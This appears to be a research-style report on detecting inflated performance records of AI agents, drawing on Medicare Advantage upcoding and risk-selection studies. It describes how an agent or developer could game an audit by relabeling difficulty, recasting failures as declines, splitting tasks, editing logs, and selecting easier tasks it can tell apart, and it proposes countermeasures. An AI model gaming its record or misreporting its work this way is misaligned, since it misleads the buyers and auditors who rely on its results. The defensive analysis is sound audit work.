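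Real results usually vary more than these formulas predict, because no risk adjustment captures every difference between cases. Analysts can widen the limits to allow for this extra variation, known as overdispersion, or use a hierarchical model. The choice of method affects who gets flagged. Pavlou and colleagues compared three such methods on 41 British hospitals that perform heart surgery. Between them, the methods flagged three hospitals, but only one was flagged by all three methods. Among 88 hospitals that perform angioplasty, they flagged seven, of which two were flagged by all three. A funnel plot with no allowance for overdispersion flagged several more.

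Wide limits in turn miss real differences. In *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) studied 88 Dutch intensive care units from 2013 to 2023. Only 12 of 877 yearly results fell outside the widened 99.8% limits, but differences remained even among results inside the 95% limits. For two similar patients in two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically about 13% higher in the worse unit. Some units had more deaths than expected year after year without ever triggering an alarm.

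Looking at several periods together would catch more of these cases, but poor results can recur by chance. An average unit has a 1 in 32 chance of being worse than expected five years in a row, so about three of 88 average units would do so. A persistently poor result can also reflect differences between patients that the records don't capture. Many alarms don't last, either. According to *Detecting Hospital Outliers in Post-Pancreatectomy Care Using Funnel Plots*, which covers 176 hospitals, only three of those flagged for 2015 to 2018 had also been flagged for 2009 to 2014. An auditor should treat an alarm as a reason to read the agent's requests and repeat the test on new ones.

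The acceptance test can also raise a false alarm when the log is very large. With half a million requests in each band, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be too large to attribute to chance, though it would hardly matter to anyone using the agent. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap is worth investigating. If an agent with a short log accepts 19 of 20 easy requests and 15 of 20 hard ones, the 20-point gap could still be luck, and the auditor needs more requests before accusing or clearing the agent.

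## Checking the records for inflated difficulty

The adjusted success rate and the acceptance test both depend on each request's difficulty label, so whoever writes the labels can improve an agent's results without changing its work. Suppose Agent B's developer picks the 60 easiest tasks that the agent accepted and relabels them as hard. The reference group's assigned chance of success on each one falls from 90% to 40%, which lowers Agent B's expected successes by 60 × 0.5 = 30.

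| | True labels | After relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests accepted | 570 of 600 (95%) | 510 of 540 (94%) |
| Hard requests accepted | 80 of 400 (20%) | 140 of 460 (30%) |
| Actual successes | 545 | 545 |
| Expected successes (*E*) | 545 | 515 |
| O/E | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Adjusted success rate | 70% | 74% |
| Successes per request received | 54.5% | 54.5% |

The false labels raise Agent B's adjusted success rate by 4 points. They also shrink its acceptance gap from 75 points to 64, because it seems to take on more hard tasks. (The table keeps *R* at 70%. Recalculating *R* from the false labels would lower every agent's adjusted rate in the same proportion, so Agent B would keep its lead.) The number of successes per request received doesn't change, because its calculation doesn't use the difficulty labels. If the adjusted rate rises while this figure stays flat, the auditor has a reason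 to check the labels.

Health researchers call the general problem coding intensity, which means recording more risk factors, or more serious ones, than others would for the same case. Even if two operators are both honest, when one records every complication in a request and the other records only the obvious ones, the first operator's agent will appear to have harder tasks.

### Recorded illness in New York and Medicare Advantage

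*Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) examined what New York's hospitals recorded about their bypass patients in the years around the first published death rates.

| Share of patients recorded as having | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina (chest pain at rest) | 14.9% | 21.8% |

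Patients are unlikely to have changed this much in two years. Green and Wintfeld estimated that the extra recording accounted for 41% of the fall in New York's risk-adjusted death rate. Much of the extra recording may have been honest, since hospitals that used to leave boxes blank now had a reason to fill them in. But it still distorts the comparison over time, because the earlier patients look healthier than they were. It also weakens the evidence that surgeons didn't avoid high-risk patients, since the 73% rise in such patients between 1990 and 1992 comes from the same kind of record.

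Insurers in Medicare Advantage have a more direct reason to record illness, because they receive more money for sicker members. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. His insurer would have received $8,010 for him in 2022, or $11,630 if his record also listed vascular disease. The government decides how much each diagnosis should add to the payment by using records from traditional Medicare, where it pays for each service and doctors have little reason to list every diagnosis. An insurer that records diagnoses more thoroughly than those doctors therefore receives more than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare.

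Higher scores could mean that the insurers' members are sicker, so researchers have looked for measures of illness that the insurers don't control. MedPAC describes several such studies. In one, patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years of their doctor joining a corporate practice, and by 35% within five years. The patients didn't use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions didn't rise. In another, laboratory tests and medical records showed no more obesity or chronic kidney disease among Medicare Advantage members than among people in traditional Medicare. But the diagnoses submitted for payment listed obesity 96% more often for Medicare Advantage members, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Diabetes was really more common among them, so some of the extra recorded illness is real.

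Death rates offer another check, since a group of members who are truly sicker should die more often. *Coding Intensity Variation Medicare Advantage* used death rates to estimate that coding inflated scores by 8.4% on average in 2014, and by 3.4% to 12.7% at the eight largest insurers. Differences this large also distort competition. UnitedHealth Group received 42% of the $33 billion that insurers gained from extra coding in 2021, according to AJMC (2025).

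Some of the extra coding is false. The Villages Health, a Florida medical group, admitted changing diagnosis codes to raise payments. Its staff added diagnoses, and sometimes treatments, to patients' files months after a visit (Central Florida Public Media, *The Villages Health’s $541 million settlement highlights the cost of ‘upcoding’*, 2026). In September 2026, federal inspectors reported that two plans run by Humana and UnitedHealthcare had frequently exaggerated their members' needs. Pifer Parduhn's *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (2026) puts the overpayments at almost $180 million over two years.

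### The dispute over the size of the problem

MedPAC projects that Medicare Advantage risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. By law, the government cuts every score by at least 5.9%. That still leaves the scores about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), which costs the government $22 billion.

To get these figures, MedPAC compares people who match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), and whether they live at home or in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference in average scores to coding. The estimate is therefore too high if Medicare Advantage members are sicker than the people they are matched with, and too low if they are healthier.

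A lower estimate comes from Albanese and three coauthors, whom the insurers' side identifies as leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, report that the four found only 1.5 to 2 percentage points of inflation left after the statutory cut. Albanese and colleagues applied the government's newest scoring rules to diagnoses from 2022, before insurers had to work with those rules. Adler and colleagues expect the new rules' real effect to be smaller than this estimate suggests, because insurers may change what they record.

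Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the pro-industry Better Medicare Alliance, compares the 1.5% to 2% with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10% and concludes that the commission greatly exaggerates. But MedPAC's figure for 2026, after the cut and under the new rules, is about 4%, so the two sides are much closer than Buck implies. Buck also cites a report that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024. This is a fair reason for caution, although most of MedPAC's latest revision came from new data. MedPAC lowered its estimate of coding intensity for 2025 from about 16% to 12%, and changes to the method account for only 0.3 percentage points of the drop. In *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argues that CMS showed its disagreement with MedPAC by keeping the cut at the legal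 minimum. That is weak evidence, since an agency can have many reasons to leave a payment rule unchanged.

The argument is hard to settle because nobody can see what a patient's record would have contained under a different insurer. An auditor of AI agents can get much closer to that comparison by having someone else rate the difficulty of the same request.

### How Medicare tries to correct for coding

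The 5.9% cut is the simplest remedy, but it treats careful and aggressive insurers alike. MedPAC found that the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's coding to about 20% above it in 2024. About half of all insurers, with 16% of members, coded so little that the cut left them underpaid. A fixed deduction from every AI vendor's difficulty ratings would likewise make honest vendors' tasks look easier than they are, and would give those vendors a reason to start inflating their ratings.

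A second remedy is to stop paying for the diagnoses that insurers find easiest to add. The new scoring rules, V28, removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes and took full effect in 2026. They also give diabetes the same weight whether or not the record lists complications, because insurers had been recording complications far more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did. MedPAC calculates that coding intensity in 2024 would have been about 9% under V28 alone, compared with 18% under the old rules. The insurers that coded most intensively generally lost the most. But three insurers with a coding intensity of almost 15% under the old rules had 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28, depending on which diagnoses they had favored.

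Insurers have adapted to such changes before. In *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, Correa and Patil note that the full 5.9% cut first applied in 2018, when inflation after the cut was about 4%. By 2022, that inflation had reached about 10%. Companies already sell training and AI software for coding under V28.

CMS has also considered where diagnoses come from. Many insurers pay staff to reread medical charts for diagnoses that doctors didn't submit. MedPAC estimates that these chart reviews and insurers' health questionnaires produced about half of coding intensity in 2023. For 2027, CMS proposed to ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that don't link to a recorded visit, and expected to save $7.12 billion. Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, points out that CMS seems to have assumed that insurers will find other ways to record only a few of the lost diagnoses. In 2026 CMS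 finalized rules that exclude diagnoses from certain sources, according to American Action Forum's *Risk Adjustment and Coding in Medicare Advantage*.

An auditor of agents could copy both ideas. A label such as "frustrated customer" depends heavily on who is judging, so the auditor might drop it, or count a label only if a rater can point to the words in the request that support it. But with fewer labels, each grade of difficulty covers a wider range of tasks, which gives an agent more room to pick the easier ones within it.

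### Record-validation audits

CMS also checks diagnoses directly through risk-adjustment data-validation audits, in which reviewers compare a sample of the diagnoses that an insurer submitted with the patients' medical records. If the record doesn't support a diagnosis, the insurer has to return the money. For payments up to 2017, CMS audited roughly 5% of contracts a year and sampled 201 members from each.

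MedPAC cites summaries of 90 such audits from 2011 to 2013, of which 71 found that the government had paid too much overall. But the audits have recovered little money, because insurers had to repay only the errors in the sample. Suppose a plan has 20,000 members and gains an average of $500 per member from inflated coding. It gains $10 million in total, but an audit of 201 members recovers only about $100,000. If the chance of an audit is 1 in 20, its expected repayment is about $5,000. AIR's *Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Risks in Medicare Advantage*, based partly on interviews with experts, adds that a backlog and long appeals further weaken the audits.

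In 2023, CMS issued a rule that would let it apply the sample's error rate to a larger group of members in the same contract. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because CMS had changed its justification between the proposed and final versions. The government appealed. *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* (Brewer, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed doubtful of the government's position at a hearing on October 5, 2026. CMS has said it will audit every contract, but Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* says audits already under way must proceed without this extrapolation.

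Humana's case also involved the question of how to treat errors in the reference data. The traditional Medicare records that the government used to set the price of each diagnosis contain unsupported diagnoses too. Insurers therefore argue that CMS should recover payments only for errors beyond that normal rate, and an earlier version of the audit method included such an offset. An auditor of AI agents faces the same problem if they correct the audited agent's labels but leave errors in the labels used to calculate the reference group's success rates. The simplest solution is to apply the same check to both sets of labels.

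These audits also miss much of coding intensity by design. If an insurer records a real illness that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have recorded, the diagnosis passes the audit and still raises the insurer's payment above what the patient would otherwise have cost. Similarly, an auditor who only checks whether each difficulty label is true won't detect a developer that looks for complications in the tasks its agent completed but not in those it declined.

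### Ways to inflate an agent's record

Nobody appears to have measured coding intensity in AI agents' records, so the methods and checks below are inferences from health care and from the arithmetic of the audit.

| Entry the agent or developer controls | How it can flatter the agent | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the task | Makes a simple request sound complex | Rate the original request without the summary |
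| Difficulty label | Moves easy accepted tasks into the hard band | Have outsiders re-rate a sample blind |
| Reason for declining | Gets hard requests excluded as out of scope | Compare it with rules and permissions on file |
| Number of tasks in a request | Splits successes and merges failures | Fix the count before work begins |
| Accepted or declined | Turns failures into declines | Look at the work done before the decline |
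| Any entry, edited later | Adds difficulty once the result is known | Store the log so that changes leave a trace |

In health care, some insurers already claim that AI note-taking tools lead hospitals to record more severe illness. The American Hospital Association calls this claim unsubstantiated in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) and says that patients really are sicker. Its evidence includes a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in an index of how sick hospital patients are. But that index depends partly on hospitals' own diagnosis codes, so it can't show whether the patients or the records changed.

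The summary is probably the entry an agent can most easily inflate by accident. The agent might describe a request to reset a password as "resolve an authentication failure across several systems," which is accurate but sounds much harder. So raters should see only the original text and attachments. If long attachments make a summary necessary, a model from another developer can write one for every request, accepted or declined.

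In a blind re-rating, the raters don't know which agent handled a request, what happened to it or how the developer labeled it. Suppose the auditor draws 50 of the 140 tasks that Agent B accepted and its developer labeled hard. About 21 of them will be easy tasks with false labels. Raters who misjudge one request in ten would disagree with about 22 of the 50 labels, compared with 5 if all the labels were correct. Finding rarer inflation takes a larger sample. If only 5% of the labels are false, a sample of 30 has about a 21% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance.

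The sample should also include declined requests, because a developer can hide cream-skimming by relabeling hard ones as easy. If Agent B's developer marked 200 of the 320 hard requests it declined as easy, its recorded acceptance rates would be 71% for easy requests and 40% for hard ones. The gap would fall from 75 points to 31, and the adjusted success rate would not change. Honest mistakes should occur in both directions and be about equally common among accepted and declined requests. If nearly all the errors make accepted work look harder or declined work look easier, carelessness is unlikely to explain them.

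The auditor can also look for inflation in the results, much as researchers look for it in death rates. With the 60 false labels, Agent B would succeed on about 86 of its 140 "hard" tasks, or 61%, while the reference group succeeds on 40%. On easy tasks, their success rates would be the same. An agent that is good at hard tasks would show the same pattern, so the gap is only a reason to reread those requests.

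An agent could write "no access" on any hard request it disliked, so its stated reasons for declining need outside evidence. The surrounding software stores the permission settings from that time, which will show whether the agent had access.

Reclassifying failures as declines can help an agent even though it makes the agent look less willing to work. Agent B fails on 57 of its 570 easy tasks. If its developer records 40 of those failures as hand-offs, expected successes fall from 545 to 509 and the adjusted success rate rises from 70% to 75%. The recorded acceptance rate for easy requests drops to 88%, so the acceptance gap also narrows, from 75 points to 68. The rule suggested earlier for abandoned runs works here too. A hand-off counts as a failed attempt if the agent has already made a relevant change. An agent might respond by handing tasks over before it changes anything, but the next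 worker would then at least have no partial changes to deal with.

Splitting and merging tasks raise O/E most when done after the result is known. Suppose an agent attempts 100 equally difficult tasks and matches the reference group with 70 successes. If its developer splits 20 of the successes in two, the record has 90 successes on 120 tasks, and O/E rises from 1.00 to 1.07. If the developer also merges 20 of the failures into 10, O/E rises to 1.17. Whoever counts the tasks should therefore not know the outcomes, and should follow a written rule, such as counting one task for each separate result the user asked for.

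Tamper-evident storage should expose backdating like that at The Villages Health. The software calculates a hash for each log entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each calculation includes the previous entry's hash, so a change to one entry alters every hash after it. If the operator sends the latest hash to the auditor each day, the operator can't rewrite an old entry without the auditor noticing. This shows only that nobody changed an entry after the auditor received that day's hash, so it doesn't detect a label that was false when it was first logged.

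### What a complete log makes possible

Medicare's auditors can check a diagnosis only against the medical record, which the doctor wrote. They usually can't examine the patient as he was on the day of the visit. For much of an AI agent's work, the auditor has the exact original request and can ask an outsider to rate its difficulty or a reference panel to attempt it.

Comparing the developer's labels with independent ratings of the same tasks lets the auditor measure coding intensity directly, without assuming, as MedPAC does, that people of similar description are equally healthy. The developer's labels imply that the reference group would succeed on 79% of Agent B's accepted tasks (515 of 650), while the independent ratings imply 84% (545 of 650). If the independent ratings are accurate, the difference comes entirely from the labels. When the text leaves out part of the case, as with a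 phone call with an angry customer, a recording helps, but the auditor is still closer to Medicare's position.

A complete log also contains the requests an agent declined. An insurer's data doesn't include people who considered a plan and didn't join, so a regulator can't tell how the insurer would have coded them. MedPAC finds that insurers' records of visits are incomplete even for members.

The log can still mislead if the operator controls what goes into it. A developer could send its agent hundreds of simple test requests and log them as customers' work, or change the intake form so that routine requests arrive with pages of irrelevant detail. The best defense is to compare the log with the customer's own records. If a customer's billing system shows 1,000 complaints in a month and the agent's log shows 1,300, someone has to explain the extra 300.

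### Who should do the checking

The developer understands the system best, but it also sells the agent and gains from a high score. A signed promise of accuracy is a weak safeguard. Medicare Advantage insurers sign such a promise for the diagnoses they submit, yet most of the audits described above found overpayments. The developer can supply the log and explain it, but someone else should choose the sample and rate the requests.

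The buyer is a better candidate in some ways, since the agent's failures harm it and it may hold its own copy of the requests. But the manager who chose the agent may want it to look successful, and a small buyer won't have enough hard requests to test. An outside auditor can combine several buyers' logs, but if the developer hires and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient so that it gets hired again. Letting buyers choose the auditor, fixing the fee in advance and having a second firm re-rate part of the sample would all reduce that pressure.

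A developer could comply with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known US state laws on advanced AI, even if its customer-service agent turned away most of the hard complaints. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. As enacted, it doesn't require an independent audit of an agent's success rate or give anyone access to declined requests. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concerns severe harms.

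New York City's law on hiring software is closer in form. It requires an auditor with no financial interest in the software to compare how often it selects candidates of each sex, race and ethnicity. The acceptance gap is a similar comparison between easy and hard tasks, which the city's law doesn't cover. To cover task selection, an audit law would have to direct the auditor to the requests an agent declined as well as those it completed. In the meantime, buyers can write access to both sets of requests into their contracts, along with a clause that applies the error rate found in a sample to the whole log. A vendor that has already accepted such a clause would find it harder to raise the kind of objection that has held up Medicare's audit rule.

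## Difficulty that the agent sees and the auditor does not

Even accurate labels leave out some of what makes a task hard. Some requests in a difficulty band are easier than others, and an agent may be able to tell which. Hidden difficulty is difficulty that the agent can detect but the audit's records don't capture. An agent that uses it to pick the easier tasks within a band looks more capable than it is.

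Suppose the 400 hard requests from the earlier example are of two kinds. The reference group succeeds on 60% of the first 200 and 20% of the other 200, but the auditor can't tell the two kinds apart and expects a 40% success rate on all 400. A new Agent C (unrelated to the one in the step-count example) can tell them apart. It is exactly as able as the reference group and accepts as many easy and hard requests as Agent B did, but all 80 of its hard requests are of the kind on which the reference group succeeds 60% of the time.

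| | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 570 easy tasks | 513 | 513 |
| Successes on 80 hard tasks | 32 | 48 |
| Expected successes on those hard tasks | 32 | 32 |
| O/E on hard tasks | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| O/E overall | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Adjusted success rate | 70% | 72% |

Luck could just about explain Agent C's overall ratio, but not its ratio on hard tasks, since an ordinary agent would usually complete between 23 and 41 of the 80. A buyer would conclude that Agent C is unusually good at hard work and might send it the other 320 hard requests, on which it would succeed only 35% of the time. A longer record of the same kind would only make the buyer more confident. Direct standardization makes the error worse because it applies Agent C's 60% to all the hard requests and gives the agent a rate of 78%.

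The acceptance test still detects Agent C, which declines four out of five hard requests. It would miss an agent that accepted half the requests in each difficulty band, choosing easy requests at random but only the easier of the hard ones. That agent would have no acceptance gap and an adjusted success rate of 78%.

### How insurers responded to risk adjustment

Until 2004, Medicare paid private insurers for each member based mainly on facts such as age and sex, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's medical costs. The government then began to phase in a formula that also included about 70 groups of illnesses and explained 11%. In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014) argue that a more accurate formula can increase the government's overpayments. They illustrate this with three equally common types of people.

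| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cost | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Insurer's cost of attracting this type | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment before risk adjustment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Insurer's profit before | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment after risk adjustment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Insurer's profit after | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Insurers must accept everyone who applies, but they can influence who does, for example through advertising or extra benefits. Before risk adjustment, the payment is the average cost of all three types, so the insurer attracts healthy people and the government overpays by 3 for each. After risk adjustment, the payment is the average cost within each recorded group, which is 9.5 for anyone with cancer. The insurer now prefers people in remission, and the government overpays by 3.5 for each. If the insurer had kept its healthy members, the overpayment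 would have dropped to zero. The insurer's profit falls from 2 to 1.5 because finding the cheaper cancer patients costs more.

Whether the new formula saves money depends on how much costs vary within the cancer group. If the two costs were 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the payment would still be 9.5 and the insurer would still seek out people in remission, but the overpayment would be only 2.5, small enough for the new formula to save money.

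Costs vary much more among sick people than among healthy ones. Nobody can cost less than zero, so the government can overpay by at most about $3,500 for someone with a risk score of 0.5. Among people with a score of 5, an insurer that avoids the costliest tenth receives an average of over $9,000 more per person than the rest cost. Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency from 2001 to 2003, explained why insurers had stopped looking only for healthy people: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000."

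Agents' results have a similar limit. O/E can't exceed 1.11 on easy tasks but can reach 2.5 on hard ones, so hidden difficulty can distort results most on hard tasks, where a buyer most needs to know how good an agent is.

To see what insurers did, Brown and colleagues used a survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to records of their care. Private insurers didn't report their members' costs, so the researchers took people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan and compared their costs in the year before the move with the costs of people who stayed.

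| People who joined a private plan, compared with those who stayed | Before 2004 | Change from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly medical cost | $2,847 lower | No clear change |
| Risk score | 0.305 lower | Up 0.106 |
| Cost compared with others who had the same score | About equal | Down $1,218 |

After the change, insurers attracted people with higher risk scores, which closed about a third of the gap. But the new members' medical costs were still just as far below those of the people who stayed, so the new members had become cheap for their scores. The rise in scores is only weakly significant in the full sample but clearer without the sickest 1%, for whom the formula still paid too little.

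One illness category closely resembles Agent C's hard band. The formula set the same payment for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although treating breast cancer cost about $1,900 a year less than treating prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join a private plan, while men did not.

The evidence on total overpayments is weaker. Brown and colleagues estimate that overpayments rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for each person who joined after 2003 and fell by about $700 for each person who had joined earlier, but they warn of a large margin of error. They also used deaths as a stand-in for costs. Members of private plans were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare. The old formula accounted for about three-quarters of that advantage before 2004, and the new one for less than 30% of it afterward. This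 implies that selection raised overpayments by about $317 per member.

In a working-paper version, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2011) estimated total overpayments at $30 billion in 2006, nearly 8% of Medicare spending. The published abstract reports only that there is no evidence of a net reduction. The cost comparison after the change relies on fewer than 500 people who switched, in years when the new formula determined only 30% to 75% of the risk score.

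Later findings conflict. Brown and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse that found less selection in 2007 and 2008. Its title associates the new formula with the improvement. MedPAC's 2012 report, using data on all Medicare members, found about as much selection in those years as Brown and colleagues had. If selection did fall, the reason might be that Medicare raised payments across the board in those years. If all the payments in the three-type example rise by 20%, an insurer can earn 3.4 by attracting only the person in remission, or 4.8 by taking all three. Similarly, a vendor that earns a good margin on every attempt has less reason to let its agent choose which tasks to attempt.

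### Favorable selection today

Favorable selection means ending up with cases that turn out better or cheaper than their recorded risk predicts. MedPAC projects that in 2026 the government will pay private insurers $76 billion (14%) more than their members would cost in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion, or about 11 percentage points, to favorable selection and most of the rest to coding intensity.

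MedPAC starts with people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan. It compares their costs in the year before they switched with what their risk scores predicted, then estimates how that difference changes as some members leave and others' costs return to normal. It applies the results to members outside the study group, including those who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible. To do this, it matches them with switchers by the year they joined, whether they had Medicaid, and whether they died within the next two years. In 2023, members would have cost about 91% of what their scores predicted, so payments were about 10% too high. The excess stayed between 9% and 11% from 2015 to 2023, even as private plans grew.

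This can happen without an insurer targeting anyone. A plan with a short list of approved doctors may put off people who regularly see several specialists but not people who rarely see a doctor. Two people who differ in this way have the same risk score if they have the same diagnoses. MedPAC says the available data often can't separate the causes.

An agent could behave like Agent C without anyone intending it either. The scoring rule described earlier adds a point for a success and subtracts one for a failure, so an attempt earns an average of 0.2 points if the chance of success is 60%, and −0.6 if it is 20%. A model trained under that rule would learn to accept the hard tasks it is more likely to complete and decline the others. Customers could produce the same result by giving their messiest problems to a person they trust.

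Insurers dispute the estimate. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), by Lieberman and Ginsburg, describes two studies that insurers' associations supported. In one, FTI Consulting objects that MedPAC uses data from traditional Medicare, and none from private plans, to estimate what the plans' members would cost. In the other, the data company Inovalon used the plans' records and concluded that the plans attract costlier members than traditional Medicare does. Inovalon followed 10,287 people who joined a plan within three months of turning 65.

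Lieberman and Ginsburg reply that the plans' records are too incomplete to compare with traditional Medicare's, and that recent retirees don't represent all 35 million members. They add that another Inovalon study found more favorable selection than MedPAC did among people who joined when first eligible. They aren't neutral, since they helped write a study FTI criticized, and Ginsburg is a former vice chair of MedPAC. But FTI's complaint about the missing data doesn't show the estimate is too high.

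A more serious weakness is that many members were never in traditional Medicare, so nobody can observe what they would have cost there. MedPAC cites two studies that found even stronger favorable selection among such people. It also checks its estimate against insurers' bids. Unadjusted for selection and coding, the bids would imply that private plans spend 28% less on members' care than traditional Medicare would. Adjusting for both lowers the figure to 18%, much closer to the 12% to 16% in three recent studies, although MedPAC acknowledges that those studies have limitations too.

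### What the auditor can see in the same request

Unlike a Medicare regulator, who never meets the patient, an auditor with a complete log can often give the same task to other agents. If a reference panel attempted the 80 hard tasks that Agent C accepted, it would succeed on about 48 of them. This would raise the expected number of successes from 32 to 48, and Agent C's apparent skill would disappear. At the coding prices given earlier, having five agents attempt those 80 tasks would cost at most $400.

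If rerunning the accepted tasks is impractical or too expensive, the auditor can train a model to predict, from the text alone, which hard requests the agent accepts. Suppose Agent C usually accepts requests that include an error message and declines those that don't. The auditor can then divide the hard band by that feature and estimate a success rate for each part. Brown and colleagues similarly suggest that if Medicare patients with a particular illness start moving to private plans, the government could take this as a sign that the plans can easily find the cheap cases, and lower the payment for that illness.

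Medicare's usual way of updating its formula has the opposite effect. Medicare recalculates the payment from the people who remain in traditional Medicare, whose average cost is higher if the cheaper patients have left. An AI audit would repeat this mistake if its reference group were the staff who handle the requests the agent declines. Agent C leaves them 120 of the better hard requests and all 200 of the worse ones. With the same ability, they would succeed on 35% of these, and Agent C's O/E on hard tasks would rise from 1.5 to 1.7. The reference group should instead attempt a random sample of all the requests.

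Other agents' results can't reveal difficulty that is specific to the audited agent. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes how hard a question is for people from a model's own chance of answering it correctly on any one attempt. Suppose the panel succeeds on 40% of all hard requests, whatever they contain, while Agent C succeeds on 60% of those with spreadsheets and 20% of those with scanned forms. If Agent C accepts only the spreadsheet requests, its O/E of 1.5 fairly describes that work, which it does better than the panel, but would mislead a buyer who wants to know how it handles scanned forms.

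An agent may also explore a task before deciding whether to take it. For a request that looks routine, it might open the customer's files, find half of them missing, and hand the case over. Raters and the panel can consider the missing files only if the log stored the customer's folder as it was at that moment.

### How well models predict their own success

An agent can exploit hidden difficulty only if it can tell which tasks it is likely to complete. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering each model a series of nine contracts for short programming tasks, which it could accept or decline. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The model had about a 50% chance of solving each task, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had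 succeeded.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate during the series and made roughly zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It could tell to some extent from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but at first it was too confident to decline many contracts. That ability did not improve during the series. Both models made broadly sensible decisions given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

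Overconfidence gives an auditor little protection, because an overconfident model can still rank tasks correctly by difficulty and pick the easier one. For example, it might estimate its chances of success at 95% on one task and 85% on another when the true figures are 60% and 20%.

On longer tasks, models predict their own success only slightly better than chance. Kaddour and colleagues had each model read a software project without changing it, then estimate the probability that an agent built on the same model would make the required repair. On 100 difficult tasks, the AUC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 0.5 is chance. With so few tasks, even the best result could be luck. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between tasks.

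For comparison, Agent C knows exactly which kind each hard request is, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71 within the hard band. An agent that sorted the same requests into two groups with an AUC of 0.64 would succeed on about 53% of those it judged easier, for an O/E of 1.3. So even a weak ability to judge difficulty could noticeably inflate a result. But the AUC would probably be lower within a band than across a whole set of tasks, because the auditor has already separated the obviously easy requests from the obviously hard ones.

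Starting the work doesn't reliably improve an agent's predictions of whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success again after every step of a software repair. Claude Sonnet models' predictions improved in the early steps, then became worse than they were at the start, while most OpenAI models' predictions improved as the work progressed. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts, and that the average fall was slightly larger in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed.

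For an audit, it matters even more whether a model's internal activity contains information about its chances of success that an outsider couldn't get from the same request. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes, simple statistical models that read a language model's internal activity. The probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activity or another model's activity on the same question. Over whole sets of questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage, partly because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

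*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from models trained to make the predictions. Before seeing any answers, Llama 3 70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen 2.5 72B did about as well at 78.2%. A record of past results helped more than self-knowledge. A small model trained on the records of eight models made better predictions than versions trained on only one model's record. However, it also saw the answers, which an auditor rating difficulty shouldn't use.

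These results suggest that an outsider can detect most of the difficulty that a model can. But both studies tested mainly question answering, and an agent with tools may have more information that the auditor lacks, such as which of its tools tend to fail. An auditor's record of past results is also incomplete. Agent C's record contains only the more promising hard requests, so a model trained on it would predict that Agent C does well on hard tasks.

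Language models may encode what people find hard better than what other models find hard. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), probes' predictions correlated at 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics. The correlation was 0.58 for a set of school-level problems whose difficulty was rated by language models' performance, perhaps because those ratings were noisier. If an agent chooses tasks by the kind of difficulty that people also notice, human raters could identify much of what it is responding to.

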